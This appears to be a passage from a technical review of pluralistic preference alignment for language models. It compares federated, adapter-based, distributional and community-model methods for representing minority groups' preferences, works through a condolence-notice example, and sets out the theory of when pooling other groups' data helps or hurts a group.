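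They compared it with FedBiscuit (2024), which uses clusters in a more limited way. Its clients train small "selectors" that predict which of two replies people prefer, and clients with similar preferences can share a selector. But the server uses the results to train one language model for everybody, so Koo and colleagues classify FedBiscuit with the methods that average out differences in preferences.

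In the main tests, ten clients used Anthropic's HH dataset. Some had only comparisons that raters judged for helpfulness, and the others only comparisons judged for harmlessness. GPT-4o compared the fine-tuned model's replies with those of an unchanged model. The table gives the win rates for Qwen-2 0.5B, a very small model, when clients with a given preference made up half of the total and when they made up a fifth.

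| Method | Helpfulness: half of clients | Helpfulness: a fifth | Harmlessness: half of clients | Harmlessness: a fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedBiscuit | 48.9% | 44.2% | 75.1% | 70.2% |
| FedVPA-GP | 66.5% | 64.9% | 89.2% | 87.2% |

When the share of clients holding a preference fell from half to a fifth, that preference's win rate fell by about five points under FedBiscuit and two under FedVPA-GP. The adapted model therefore protected the minority better, and it also scored higher overall. Most of the gain came from using $z$ rather than from the two additions. With equal groups, the plain federated version of variational preference learning already reached 62.2% on helpfulness and 84.6% on harmlessness. The additions mattered more for clients that hadn't taken part in training. In a separate test with 20 clients, the plain version scored 49.3% and 75.2% for these clients, while FedVPA-GP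 scored 63.2% and 91.2%.

The test was easy in one respect, because the researchers set the number of clusters to two and the data contained exactly two kinds of client. HH is also limited, as noted earlier, because its raters differed in their instructions rather than their values.

The published formula doesn't fully explain the gains either. It adjusts the scores for "first reply" and "second reply" by an amount that depends on $z$ but not on the content of the replies. If $z$ is fixed for a client, the adjustment can only favor the first position or the second. To reverse a preference between religious and secular condolences, it would have to depend on their content. During training, the encoder also calculates a $z$ from each individual pair, which may explain some of the gains.

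### Private adapters

The personal part can also be an adapter that stays with each client. *Personalized Federated Direct Preference Optimization via LoRA Adapters* (Jiang and Sarkar, 2026) uses LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, which changes a large matrix of weights by adding the product of two thin ones. For a 768-by-768 matrix, which has 589,824 weights, the adapter has 12,288. Each client trains the shared base and its own adapter together on its comparisons, then sends only its changes to the base to the server, which averages them.

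Their theorem is about how quickly the shared base settles. It bounds the average squared size of the gradient, which measures how strongly the training data are still pushing the base to change. In ordinary federated direct preference optimization, this bound contains a term proportional to

$$\kappa^2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}\,\big\|\nabla \mathcal{L} - \nabla \mathcal{L}^i\big\|^2$$

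which measures how far each client's gradient is from the average gradient. With a fixed step size, longer training doesn't remove that term.

The personalized bound replaces $\kappa^2$ with $\kappa_{\text{eff}}^2$, the disagreement that remains after each client's adapter has absorbed as much as it can. It also adds a term, $C\varepsilon_\phi$, for adapters that haven't finished training. The new bound is therefore lower only if

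$$16L^2\eta^2E\,\big(\kappa^2 - \kappa_{\text{eff}}^2\big) > C\varepsilon_\phi$$

where $L$ limits how fast the gradient can change, $\eta$ is the step size, and $E$ is the number of training steps a client takes per round.

Jiang and Sarkar show that the inequality $\kappa_{\text{eff}}^2 < \kappa^2$ holds only approximately, and only if the clients' adapters change the model along similar directions. Two groups that push the same weights in opposite directions can meet that condition, but groups that disagree about unrelated things may not. The adapters also can't absorb disagreement that affects parts of the model they don't modify.

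In the experiments, the gradient was smaller with private adapters than with the ordinary method. On SHP, a dataset of Reddit answers ranked by votes, its size fell from about 0.2 to about 0.02, but accuracy also fell slightly, from 82% to 80%, and the training loss was slightly higher. On HH, the gradient also shrank, and accuracy rose slightly, from 92% to about 95%.

These accuracy figures are weak evidence of how well the method serves a minority. Jiang and Sarkar used five clients with 120 comparisons each and a model with only 82 million parameters. They split the comparisons among clients at random, so the setup didn't give clients opposite preferences. They also measured accuracy on the training comparisons, which rewards memorization. The measured disagreement between clients' gradients fell by 85–90% on SHP, but they acknowledge that ordinary training may explain some of the drop.

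### In what sense it is still one model

A model that reads a user embedding uses the same weights for every user, and only the input differs. Ramesh and colleagues also vary only the input, by putting the group's name in the prompt. With adapters, the weights differ slightly between users or groups. The adapters in Jiang and Sarkar's experiments add about 0.2% to the model's weights, and FedVPA-GP's extra parts add a similar share.

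Two versions can behave very differently even when the personal part is small. In FedRep, changing the sign of one number in the head can reverse a group's preference on every faith question. The groups share the model's command of language, its factual knowledge and the features it uses to distinguish replies, but they need not agree on which reply is better. A developer can check whether the personal part has any effect by swapping two groups' adapters or embeddings. If the replies stay the same, the groups are effectively using the same model, and the minority's preferences may have been erased.

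In bounded personalization, limits in the shared weights may not survive adaptation, which can weaken a model's safety training. A developer who tests only the shared base hasn't tested the versions that people use. Private adapters make testing harder because the server can't inspect them. Jiang and Sarkar warn that these adapters could store harmful or biased preferences that averaging would have moderated, and recommend monitoring or regular audits. But auditing an adapter reveals something about the preferences of the people who trained it.

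### Practical objections

Many groups will have little data, but with FedRep or reward factorization, a group with access to good shared features only has to learn a few numbers. Shenfeld and colleagues infer a user's weights from ten responses. In their tests with people, the adapted replies beat the default replies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, 67% of the time. This is better evidence than a simulation, but the gain is an average over users, so it doesn't show that ten responses are enough for someone whose preferences the shared reward functions describe badly.

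A user's group may also be unknown. FedVPA-GP can estimate $z$ for a new client without further training, but it needs some of that client's comparisons. A first-time user who types "I'm struggling with a loss" into a chatbot hasn't supplied any. Gârbacea suggests that a model should track its uncertainty about a user's preferences and ask when that uncertainty is high. It could ask what kind of comfort would help, which is less intrusive than asking about religion. If it doesn't ask, it has to use a default, and a default learned from pooled data will usually favor the majority. Developers therefore still have to decide how an adapted model should respond to new users.

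Storage is a smaller problem, especially for groups. An adapter typically takes up megabytes, so adapters for 1,000 groups would fit in several gigabytes. Gârbacea cites S-LoRA, a system that serves thousands of adapters at once on a single graphics processor, but concedes that moving them in and out of memory still limits speed. Training needn't take much longer either. A round of FedVPA-GP takes about 1.18 times as long as a round of ordinary federated direct preference optimization.

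Privacy is harder to protect, because a record of someone's preferences can reveal their religion, politics or health even if the person never mentions them. Gârbacea recommends collecting as little data as possible and using federated learning and differential privacy, which adds random noise to limit what anyone can learn about one person. Ditto sends the server only what ordinary federated training would, and the personal models stay with the clients. FedVPA-GP also sends a 256-byte summary of each client's preferences in each round, which the server uses to sort clients into clusters and passes on to other clients. A religious group could be identifiable from its summary even if it kept every comparison private. Private adapters avoid sending such a summary, but Jiang and Sarkar note that an attacker may be able to reconstruct some of a client's data from its updates to the shared base.

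## One model that keeps the disagreement inside it

Using a separate adapter for each group requires knowing which group the user belongs to, and a user who sees only one group's version doesn't learn what other groups think. For example, a nurse writing to a family without knowing their beliefs needs to learn what religious and secular families each find comforting, and how common each view is. A single model can learn this if it is trained to predict disagreement rather than resolve it.

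### The case for learning the disagreement

Pooled training and max–min training both settle the conflict during training, so a developer who later prefers another rule has to train again. A model that has learned what each group thinks leaves the choice open. Let $P(y \mid x, g)$ be the chance that a member of group $g$ gives answer $y$ to question $x$. If the groups don't overlap and $w_g$ is each group's share of the population, the overall spread of answers is

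$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_g w_g\, P(y \mid x, g)$$

The same weights can therefore answer as a named group would or reproduce the overall spread of answers. The overall spread alone isn't enough to recover each group's answers, because many different combinations of groups produce the same spread.

Averaging also assumes that people differ only slightly. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) examined two datasets of repeated human judgments and found that the judgments often form clusters or opposing camps instead of scattering a little around a mean. Averaging removes small scatter, which might be carelessness, but when people split into two opposing camps, it can produce a score that nobody gave.

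### Training on the whole spread of answers

The simplest method is to put the group's name in the prompt, as Ramesh and colleagues do, and train the model on all of the group's answers instead of only the most popular one. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, tested training on all the answers, though without naming groups, on a small Llama model and the US surveys in OpinionQA. When one survey asked how much priority the government should give to education spending, 53.8% chose "a top priority", 34.0% "important, but not a top priority", 8.2% "a lower priority" and 3.9% "should not be done". Jo used all four shares as the target and minimized

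$$-\sum_y P(y \mid x)\,\log Q(y \mid x)$$

where $P$ is the human spread and $Q$ is the model's. This loss is lowest when the two are equal. A reward model learns an 80–20 split in the same way, but here no reinforcement learning phase follows to remove it.

On questions held out of training, the fine-tuned model's average distance from the human answers was 0.13, compared with 0.22 across the dataset before fine-tuning. Flattening the original model's probabilities by the same factor on every question reduced its error to 0.17, so some of that error was overconfidence. A model that Jo trained on answers from the game show *Family Feud* lost its creative ability. Training on one survey topic helped with another only when the two were related, as politics and trust in institutions are.

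### Predicting a spread of scores

When the labelers' groups are unknown, a reward model can still record disagreement by predicting a distribution of scores for each reply. Siththaranjan and colleagues call this distributional preference learning. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) sorts such models into three families. Some predict a mean and a variance, some predict a probability for each of several score levels, and some combine several reward models.

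The choice between a bell curve and separate score levels matters when people are in two camps. Suppose half of them score a faith-affirming reply at +3 and the other half at −3. A bell curve fitted to these scores peaks at zero, a score nobody gave. A model with separate score levels can put half of the probability on +3 and half on −3.

Comparisons alone also can't show how large the spread is. If scores follow bell curves and the gap between two replies averages 1 with a standard deviation of 1.2, 80% of people are predicted to prefer the first. The prediction is the same if the gap averages 10 with a standard deviation of 12. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* therefore adds coarse labels of each reply's quality, which set the scale.

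A spread of scores still doesn't show who holds which view. If half of people like reply A and half like reply B, the same people may like both, or each reply may appeal to a different half. The predicted spreads are the same either way. A developer can use such a model to spot divisive replies, but not to pick the right reply for a religious user.

### Combining community models at the time of use

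In *Modular Pluralism*, Feng, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) keep each group's views in a separate small model alongside a large one. They fine-tuned six copies of Mistral-7B, each on text from one community. Three used left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news, and three used the equivalent parts of the forum site Reddit. Each community model writes a comment on every question. The large model, whose weights never change, then uses the comments in one of three ways, matching the three forms of pluralism that Sorensen and colleagues describe.

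- To show a range of views, it summarizes all the comments in one reply.
- To answer from a named viewpoint, it picks the comment that fits that viewpoint best and bases its reply on it.
- To reproduce a population's spread, it answers once per comment and averages the resulting probabilities, weighting each community by its share of the population.

A developer can add a missing community without retraining the large model. This also works for a commercial model whose weights are private, as long as its provider shares the probabilities of its answers.

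Feng and colleagues tested the third method on GlobalOpinionQA, a set of survey answers from many countries. They measured the Jensen–Shannon distance between the model's probabilities and each country's answers, where zero is a perfect match. The distance fell by 14.9% on average, but by 25.8% for the United States and only 9.3% for Nigeria. With the base version of Llama2-13B, the US distance fell from 0.283 to 0.217, while Nigeria's rose from 0.274 to 0.296. The community models had learned mostly from American text. Adding a model trained on descriptions of African culture cut the distance for Nigeria and Kenya by 6.7%, and adding one for Asian culture cut it for Japan and India by 5.2%.

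A community can have its own model and still have no effect on what users read, because the large model may leave that model's comments out of the final reply. On average, only 51.2% of the community models' comments were reflected anywhere in the final reply, and about a third of the reply's sentences came from none of them. Jo points out that the method also assumes each community model represents its population well, which is hard to test. For example, people who post on a right-leaning forum may not have the same opinions as people who vote for right-leaning parties.

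### Many viewpoints from one model

*Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) replaces the trained community models with prompts. Its method uses no survey answers and has three stages.

The method uses age and gender for every question, and a language model chooses which other attributes matter. For a question asking Belgians about Germany's influence in the European Union, the model added education and religion. The method then lists every combination of these attributes and estimates each one's share of the population by multiplying percentages from public statistics. If 40% of people have degrees and 60% are Christian, it assumes that 24% are Christians with degrees, which is wrong if education and religion are related.

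Second, a model invents a person for each group and writes several opinions that person might hold. For Belgian Christian men of working age with degrees, it invented "Pieter", a software engineer. One opinion it wrote for him was that Germany has too much influence, and another was that Germany has about the right amount. Third, a model answers the survey question once for each opinion. The method then averages these answers within each group and then across groups. For each country and question, the method used about 32 groups and 88 opinions on average.

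Wu and colleagues compared this approach with Modular Pluralism on 28,763 combinations of country and question from 131 countries. One combination was Pakistan and a survey question about whether protecting the environment should take priority even if people lose jobs. With this approach, the distance from people's real answers was 8.4% to 26.4% lower than with Modular Pluralism, depending on the model and the set of questions.

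| Answer | Pakistani respondents | Modular Pluralism | Demographic Pluralism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completely agree | 30% | 24% | 28% |
| Mostly agree | 30% | 50% | 32% |
| Mostly disagree | 23% | 9% | 23% |
| Completely disagree | 16% | 17% | 17% |

This match is unusually close. Using Mistral-7B, Wu and colleagues also sorted countries by income and development and reported the average distance for each level. They reported results for health and environment questions separately.

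| Countries' resources | All questions: Modular | All questions: Demographic | Health and environment: Modular | Health and environment: Demographic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.338 | 0.285 | 0.354 | 0.297 |
| Medium | 0.320 | 0.284 | 0.351 | 0.334 |
| Low | 0.327 | 0.298 | 0.372 | 0.359 |

Demographic Pluralism did better at every resource level, but it helped countries with few resources least. On the health and environment questions, their distance fell by only 3.4%, compared with 16.1% for countries with many resources, so the gap between the two groups grew from 0.018 to 0.063. Mistral-7B gained the least of the models on these questions, so the result might be better with another model.

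Errors about individual groups can also cancel out, leaving the national total accurate. To check for this, Wu and colleagues used individual survey records to reconstruct the real answers of 79% of their groups. Generating several opinions per group instead of one reduced the distance between the estimates and these real answers from 0.381 to 0.267, nearly as large a relative gain as for whole countries. The method therefore captures some real differences between groups, but its estimates are less accurate for groups than for countries, where the distance was 0.211.

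Training on real answers can still work better than training on invented people. Wu and colleagues compared their method with one by Cao and colleagues (2025), which fine-tunes a model on survey results. On new questions, the fine-tuned Mistral-7B had a distance of 0.217, the lowest of any model tested on the full set of countries, compared with 0.292 for Demographic Pluralism. But fine-tuning did worse on the other three models. The fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B had a distance of 0.539, compared with 0.394 for the same model without fine-tuning when given only the country's name. That looks more like a training failure than evidence against using real answers.

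### Learning a minority's view from its disagreements

Many of the real comparisons a group supplies record preferences that everyone shares. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to isolate the rest. The method starts from a "global" reward model trained on broad preference data and produces one reward model per country, but the same selection of data could train a single model that is given the country's name.

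The global model scores both replies in each of the country's comparisons. If it gives the country's preferred reply $y_+$ a probability of at least $\tau$ of winning, the method drops the pair. With $\tau = 0.5$, only pairs on which the country and the global model disagree remain. Each remaining pair then gets the weight

$$W = \min\!\big(e^{(r_{\text{glo}}(y_+)\, -\, r_{\text{glo}}(y_-))/\beta},\ 1\big)$$

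where $y_-$ is the rejected reply and $\beta$ here only controls how quickly the weight falls. The weight multiplies the pair's ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. At $\beta = 1$, a South African's choice between two poems about family got a weight of about 0.75, because the global model scored the rejected poem only 0.28 points higher. A choice between two answers about whether rich people control the government got 0.25, because the gap was 1.4 points.

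The data came from PRISM, in which people rated chatbot replies in their own conversations. Oh and colleagues used participants from Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada, and left out the United States and United Kingdom, which they took to represent majority opinion. The table gives average accuracy for a small reward model from the OpenAssistant project, first on all of a country's test pairs and then only on those where the country and the global model disagree.

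| Training on the country's comparisons | All pairs | Contested pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None (the global model) | 58.6% | 0%, by definition |
| All pairs, equal weights | 62.1% | 27.4% |
| Filter only | 46.9% | 63.0% |
| Weights only | 61.1% | 18.2% |
| Filter and weights | 62.7% | 40.6% |
| Filter and weights, tuned | 63.4% | 28.7% |

The full method beat ordinary fine-tuning by about one point or less before tuning and by slightly more after it. In another test, training on the filtered pairs gave 63.7%, compared with 60.3% for a random selection of the same size, so the choice of pairs matters. But with Tülu-3-8B, a larger and more recent reward model, filtering and weighting together reduced average accuracy from 62.9% to 61.4%, while weighting alone reached 63.0%.

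Mexico had the largest gain, from 60.9% to 67.7%, and accuracy on its contested pairs rose from 34% to 55%. The reported percentages are consistent with a Mexican test set of 122 comparisons, which would make the overall gain about eight comparisons. Oh and colleagues also tested the method for four countries on GlobalOpinionQA, where average similarity to the countries' answers rose from 83.0 to 89.7. They chose those four because the method had done best on them in PRISM, but Australia's score still fell slightly.

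Training a model only on a minority's disagreements with the global model discards the judgments the minority shares with everyone else. The two accuracies in the filter-only row imply that the model got only a little over a third of the *uncontested* pairs right. It had seen only cases where the global model was "wrong", so it had partly learned to do the opposite of what the global model did. A religious user still wants religious replies to be clear, but a model trained this way has no examples showing that clarity matters.

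The definition also counts errors as cultural differences. One of the cases that diverged most from the global model was a reply about slices of cheesecake that trailed off into computer code. The weights are meant to reduce the influence of such cases, but they also reduce the influence of sincere disagreements. If the global model scores a secular condolence three points above a faith-affirming one, a religious group's opposite choice gets a weight of 0.05. The method therefore learns least from the questions on which the group differs most from the global model. Oh and colleagues defend this as protection against extreme preferences, and warn that high accuracy on contested pairs can mean a skewed model. Even so, the tuned version sides with the global model on 71% of contested pairs, so it fails to reflect the group's preferences on most of the questions that set the group apart.

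Oh and colleagues call their definition a "measurement convenience" and say that identifying authentic cultural values would require ethnographic work. They also note that treating each country as one group hides the minorities within it, and that all the data were in English, including the data from Mexico, Chile and Israel.

### A 90–10 group and a 40–60 group

Suppose a town is preparing a condolence notice after an accident, and residents ask a model whether the notice should include a prayer. In a religious group, 90% want a prayer. In a secular group of equal size, 40% do. Overall, 65% of residents want a prayer and the rest don't. The table shows how often a resident would get an answer that matches their own view.

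| Model | Religious group | Secular group |
|---|---|---|
| Always gives the overall favorite, yes | 90% | 40% |
| Matches the overall 65–35 spread | 62% | 47% |
| Gives the named group's favorite | 90% | 60% |
| Matches the named group's spread | 82% | 52% |
| Lists both views | Everyone sees their own view | Everyone sees their own view |

The model that matches the overall spread is exactly right about the town as a whole but 25 points off for each group. The error is more serious for the secular group, because most of that group opposes the prayer while most of the model's answers support it. If the religious group were four times the size of the secular group, the overall spread would be 80–20 in favor of the prayer, and only a fifth of the answers would express the secular group's majority view.

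Answering for the named group's majority corrects that, but fails the minority inside each group. The secular group is affected more, since 40% of its members want the prayer and would be told that people like them don't. Residents who don't name a group get no benefit.

A model that lists both views leaves nobody out, but it can misrepresent the religious group by making its 90–10 split look like an even debate. Adding each group's percentages fixes this if the percentages are accurate.

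### Stereotypes and misleading totals

A group label can lead a model to stereotype the user. A model told that a user is religious may put scripture in a reply about tax, or flatter the group's presumed opinions. Wu and Bodhwani point out that a change in the model's answers doesn't show that they have become more accurate. They propose measuring the distance between the distribution of the model's answers and that of the group's real answers, first without the label and then with it, and subtracting the second distance from the first. A positive result means that the label brought the model closer to the group's real answers. They also recommend including questions on which groups agree. If 70% of both groups want a short notice and the model predicts 95% for one of them, the label has introduced a difference that doesn't exist between the real groups.

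Demographic Pluralism gives each group several opinions, which defenders can argue reduces caricature. But it also uses a language model to decide which groups are plausible, and this step removed nearly half of the demographic combinations consistent with the population statistics. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this filtering can exclude real minorities. Training on people's own judgments avoids this risk for groups that have supplied enough judgments.

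The second objection is that a model can get the overall spread of answers right and still misstate every group, as in Wu and Bodhwani's example of two groups whose answers are swapped. A small error can also remove a view entirely. If a group splits 70–20–10 and the model predicts 70–30–0, it misplaces only a tenth of the probability but omits an answer given by one person in ten. Testing each group separately and checking rare answers addresses these problems, but requires enough respondents in each group.

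Better measurement doesn't help the grieving user, who still gets only one of the model's possible replies. According to *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026), a model can match a population's views overall and still handle a particular user's conversation badly. The grieving user needs a model that asks which kind of comfort they want, or one that offers both.

### When only one action is possible

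The town can publish only one notice, with or without a prayer. Even an exact model of both groups' views doesn't determine which the town should choose. Counting everyone equally favors the prayer, which satisfies 65% of residents. But always including it satisfies only 40% of the secular group, so under a max–min rule the town would toss a coin, which satisfies half of each group on average. As with pooled training, the utilitarian answer could change if those who object care more, and the survey percentages don't measure how much anyone cares.

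Wu and Bodhwani accept this limit and separate learning what people believe from deciding how to act on it. Defenders of this approach can add that every method faces the same choice, and that pooled training only hides it. A model that keeps the groups' views separate also keeps information needed for that decision. An and Du note that the best single policy can be the one with the highest average reward across types of people, but that finding it may require knowing the labelers' identities.

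Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a risk-averse rule for choosing between replies when each has a spread of scores. Suppose 80% of people score reply A at +3 and 20% score it at −5, while everyone scores reply B at +1. A has the higher average, 1.4, but a rule based on the lowest scores favors B. On jailbreak prompts, a risk-averse rule made the reward model much less likely to score the harmful reply higher, because the helpfulness and harmlessness raters had disagreed about such replies. For condolences, the same rule would reject both the faith-affirming reply and the firmly secular one, since some people dislike each, and select a bland reply that few people would have chosen.

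## When other groups' data help a group and when they hurt it

All four approaches train at least part of a model on several groups' data. For any one group, the other groups' data make the model's estimates of what the group wants less noisy, but they also pull those estimates away from what it wants when the other groups have different preferences. Which effect is larger depends mainly on how much data the group has and how far its preferences are from everyone else's.

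### Pooling or training alone

Chen and colleagues prove a theorem about this trade-off. Suppose $m$ groups hold $N$ examples between them. Group $i$ holds $n_i$ of these, and $w_i^*$ is the model it would learn from unlimited data of its own. Heterogeneity is the average squared distance between the groups' best models and the single model closest to them all:

$$R^2 = \min_w \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^m n_i\,\|w_i^* - w\|^2$$

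The theorem is about excess error, which is how much worse a group's trained model does on the group's own cases than $w_i^*$ would. Ignoring constant factors, the guarantees are

$$\text{FedAvg: } \frac{1}{N} + R^2 \qquad\qquad \text{training alone: } \frac{m}{N}$$

The $1/N$ term is noise, which shrinks as the total data grows, and the $R^2$ term is bias, which more data can't remove. A group that trains alone has no bias, but it learns from only about $N/m$ examples, so its noise is $m$ times as large. Chen and colleagues also prove that, up to a constant factor, no method can guarantee an error below the smaller of these two. FedAvg is therefore rate-optimal when $R^2$ is below the order of $m/N$, and training alone is when $R^2$ is above it.

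This suggests training one model with other groups' data and one without, testing both, and keeping the better one. But a small group can't run that test reliably. If a model predicts about 75% of choices correctly, an accuracy estimate from 20 held-out comparisons has a standard error of about ten percentage points.

Language models don't meet the theorem's conditions exactly. The theorem assumes a strongly convex loss, which has a single lowest point and rises steeply on every side of it. A neural network's loss has many equally low points because, for example, swapping two internal units changes the weights but not the model's behavior. Two groups that want identical replies could therefore have very different best weights, and $R^2$ would overstate their disagreement. The proof that no method does better also assumes that groups have similar amounts of data, which is rarely true of preference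 datasets.

The ignored constants also matter because they can be enormous, even for logistic regression, which Chen and colleagues use to build their hardest case. Training a Bradley–Terry reward model amounts to logistic regression if only the model's last layer changes. With 100 features between −1 and 1 and weights confined to a region one unit across, the constant for how steeply the loss rises is about 1/22,000, and the gap between the upper and lower bounds grows with the square of its inverse. The theorem shows how the trade-off changes with data and disagreement, but a developer can't use it to calculate the point where pooling starts to hurt.

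### Ten groups rating two replies

That point is easy to calculate for a single average. Suppose ten groups rate two condolence messages. A positive rating favors the faith-affirming message, and a negative rating favors the secular one. Each group supplies 100 ratings, with a variance of 1 within the group. The aim is to estimate one group's true average, and the error is the expected squared distance between the estimate and that average.

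A group that uses only its own ratings has an error of 1/100, or 0.01. Averaging all 1,000 ratings reduces the noise to 0.001 but adds the squared distance between the group's true average and the pooled one. If that distance is 0.05, the error is 0.001 + 0.0025 = 0.0035, so pooling helps. If it is 0.2, the error is 0.041, about four times the error from the group's own ratings.

The two methods perform equally well at a distance of 0.095, close to the theorem's threshold ($m/N$ is 0.01, which gives a distance of 0.1). This distance is less than a tenth of the spread of ratings within each group. As groups gain more data, smaller differences between them are enough to make pooling harmful. If every group had 10,000 ratings, the two methods would perform equally well at a distance of 0.0095.

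Now suppose one group has only 20 ratings and the other nine still have 100 each. The small group's own average has an error of 0.05. At a distance of 0.2, pooling gives an error of 0.041, so pooling helps the small group, although it would hurt a group with 100 ratings.

But the small group supplied only 2% of the ratings. Without them, the average of the other nine groups would have had an error of 0.043 for the small group, almost the same as before. The smallest groups can need shared data more than larger groups do, even though their own ratings have the least effect on the average.

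### Partial pooling

A developer can also mix the two averages, much as APFL mixes two sets of weights. Moving a group's estimate part of the way toward the other groups' average is called shrinkage, and Ditto's penalty does something similar to a whole model. If the group's own average has error $s$ and the other groups' average has error $q$, the best weight on the other groups' average is $s/(s+q)$, and the mixture then has error $sq/(s+q)$. The table gives the results for the three cases above.

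| Group's ratings | Distance from pooled average | Own ratings only | Pooled | Best mixture | Weight on the other groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.0100 | 0.0035 | 0.0030 | 70% |
| 100 | 0.2 | 0.0100 | 0.0410 | 0.0083 | 17% |
| 20 | 0.2 | 0.0500 | 0.0411 | 0.0231 | 54% |

The best mixture of a group's own estimate and the other groups' average always has a lower error than either one alone. A small first step toward the other groups' average reduces noise in proportion to the step, while the bias it adds grows only with the step's square. But mixing can at most halve the smaller of $s$ and $q$. The theorem shows no advantage in mixing because it ignores constant factors like this one, although the improvement would be noticeable for a small group.

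Chen and colleagues conjectured but couldn't prove that a penalty like Ditto's is rate-optimal at intermediate levels of heterogeneity. *Understanding the Statistical Accuracy-Communication Trade-off in Personalized Federated Learning with Minimax Guarantees* (2024) later proved an optimal rate for penalties of this kind. The penalty weakens as heterogeneity grows, so training with it never does worse than training alone, up to constant factors.

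These guarantees depend on choosing the right weight, which depends on the unknown distance between the small group's average and the other groups' average. In the last row of the table, a weight of 54% on the other groups helps the small group only if that distance is less than about 0.37. At larger distances, the same weight makes the small group's estimate worse than one based on its 20 ratings alone.

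Donahue and Kleinberg (2020), in *Model-sharing Games*, handle the unknown distance by treating each group's true average as a random draw. Equal-sized groups do best to pool when each has fewer than $\mu_e/\sigma^2$ examples, and to stay separate when each has more, where $\mu_e$ is the variance of the ratings within a group and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the groups' true averages. Their worked cases use $\mu_e = 10$ and $\sigma^2 = 1$, so the threshold is ten examples. The table shows the expected errors of three groups, A, B and C.

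| Examples held by A, B and C | All separate | A and B pool, C separate | All three pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5 | 2, 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5, 2 | 1.3, 1.3, 1.3 |
| 5, 5, 25 | 2, 2, 0.4 | 1.5, 1.5, 0.4 | 1.55, 1.55, 0.41 |
| 25, 25, 25 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.7, 0.7, 0.4 | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 |

In the middle row, the two small groups, A and B, do better with each other than with C, even though C has more data than both of them combined. C's data make the estimate less noisy but also less relevant to A and B, because the pooled average leans toward the group with the most data, a pattern that *Optimality and Stability in Federated Learning* (2021) also describes. Two small minorities might therefore gain more from pooling with each other than from joining the majority.

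Donahue and Kleinberg prove that some sharing always lowers a group's expected error if the group can choose how much weight to give its own data. But they warn that the expected error is an average over all the groups that might have been drawn. A group whose true average lies far from the others' can have a much higher error than that, and a minority with unusual preferences is likely to be such a group.

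### Choosing whose data to use

If the small group is near some groups and far from others, it can do better by choosing among them. In another of Donahue and Kleinberg's examples, three groups have 30 examples each and a fourth has 300. A small group's error is 0.333 with only its own data and 0.280 when it mixes its own estimate with the average of all four. It falls to 0.269 when the group sets a separate weight for each of the others.

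Bao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimizing the Collaboration Structure in Cross-Silo Federated Learning*, prove a more general bound that also covers neural networks. With high probability, group $i$'s error is at most

$$\epsilon_i^* + 2\phi + 2\sum_{j\neq i}\alpha_{ij}\,D_{ij}$$

Here $\epsilon_i^*$ is the lowest error any available model could have on the group's cases, and $\phi$ is a noise term that shrinks with more data. $\alpha_{ij}$ is the share of the training data from group $j$. $D_{ij}$, the distance between the two groups, is the largest difference in error any one model could have between them.

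According to this bound, a group should refuse partners beyond a distance that is inversely proportional to the amount of data the group has. If the total data is fixed, a group with 20 examples should accept partners up to five times as distant as a group with 100 should. Bao and colleagues describe groups with more data as more "picky".

A classifier trained to guess which of two clients a labeled example came from can be used to estimate the distance between the clients' data without moving any of it. The estimate ranges from 0, when the classifier is right half the time, to 1, when it is always right.

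This measure doesn't distinguish disagreement from a difference in subject. If two groups give opposite answers to every question, a model that is always right for one is always wrong for the other, so their distance is 1. But if one group asks only about grief and the other only about tax, their distance is also 1, because some model is always right about grief and always wrong about tax. A developer who followed the bound would keep such groups apart even though their preferences don't conflict.

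In *SP-CACW*, Kiselman and Levy (2026) weight the other clients by how much they speed up training for one target client. The target compares each client's gradient, which shows how a model's weights should change to reduce that client's loss, with its own. The best weight for client $i$ has the form

$$\alpha_i = \max\left(0,\ \frac{\lambda - C_1\|b_i\|^2}{2C_2\,\sigma_i^2}\right)$$

where $b_i$ is the average difference between the two clients' gradients, $\sigma_i^2$ is the noise in client $i$'s gradient, and $\lambda$ makes the weights sum to one. Noisy clients get less weight, and clients that differ too much get none. A client with slightly different data and little noise can be more useful than a noisy client whose data match the target's.

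The method helps most when a group has like-minded partners. If $n_0$ clients, including the target, share the same preferences, the target's guaranteed error after $T$ training steps is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n_0 T}$, compared with $1/\sqrt{T}$ for training alone. A minority with no like-minded partners has $n_0 = 1, so its guarantee is no better than the one for training alone. A small group also has to estimate the differences $b_i$ from its own noisy gradients, which makes it harder to identify the partners that would help.

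### Gradient conflict

Researchers can also look for harm while training is under way. If $g_i$ and $g_j$ are the gradients of two groups' losses, a small step of size $\eta$ that reduces group $i$'s loss changes group $j$'s by about

$$\Delta L_j \approx -\eta\,\langle g_j, g_i\rangle$$

The inner product $\langle g_j, g_i\rangle$ multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds the products. If it is negative, the step raises group $j$'s loss, and the two gradients conflict.

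*Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (2020) introduced a method called PCGrad that removes the conflicting part. When the inner product is negative, PCGrad replaces $g_i$ with

$$g_i - \frac{\langle g_i, g_j\rangle}{\|g_j\|^2}\,g_j$$

which is at right angles to $g_j$ and so, for a small enough step, neither helps nor harms group $j$. It does the same to $g_j$, and then adds or averages the results.

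Suppose a reward model has two weights, one for how clear a reply is and one for how religious it is. The step that most helps the secular group is (1, −4), and the step that most helps the religious group is (1, 1). Both groups want more weight on clarity but disagree about religion, and the inner product of their steps is 1 − 4 = −3. The average of the two steps is (1, −1.5), which raises the religious group's loss. PCGrad changes the secular group's step to (2.5, −2.5) and the religious group's to (1.18, 0.29). Their average is (1.84, −1.10), which lowers both groups' losses because it puts more weight on clarity.

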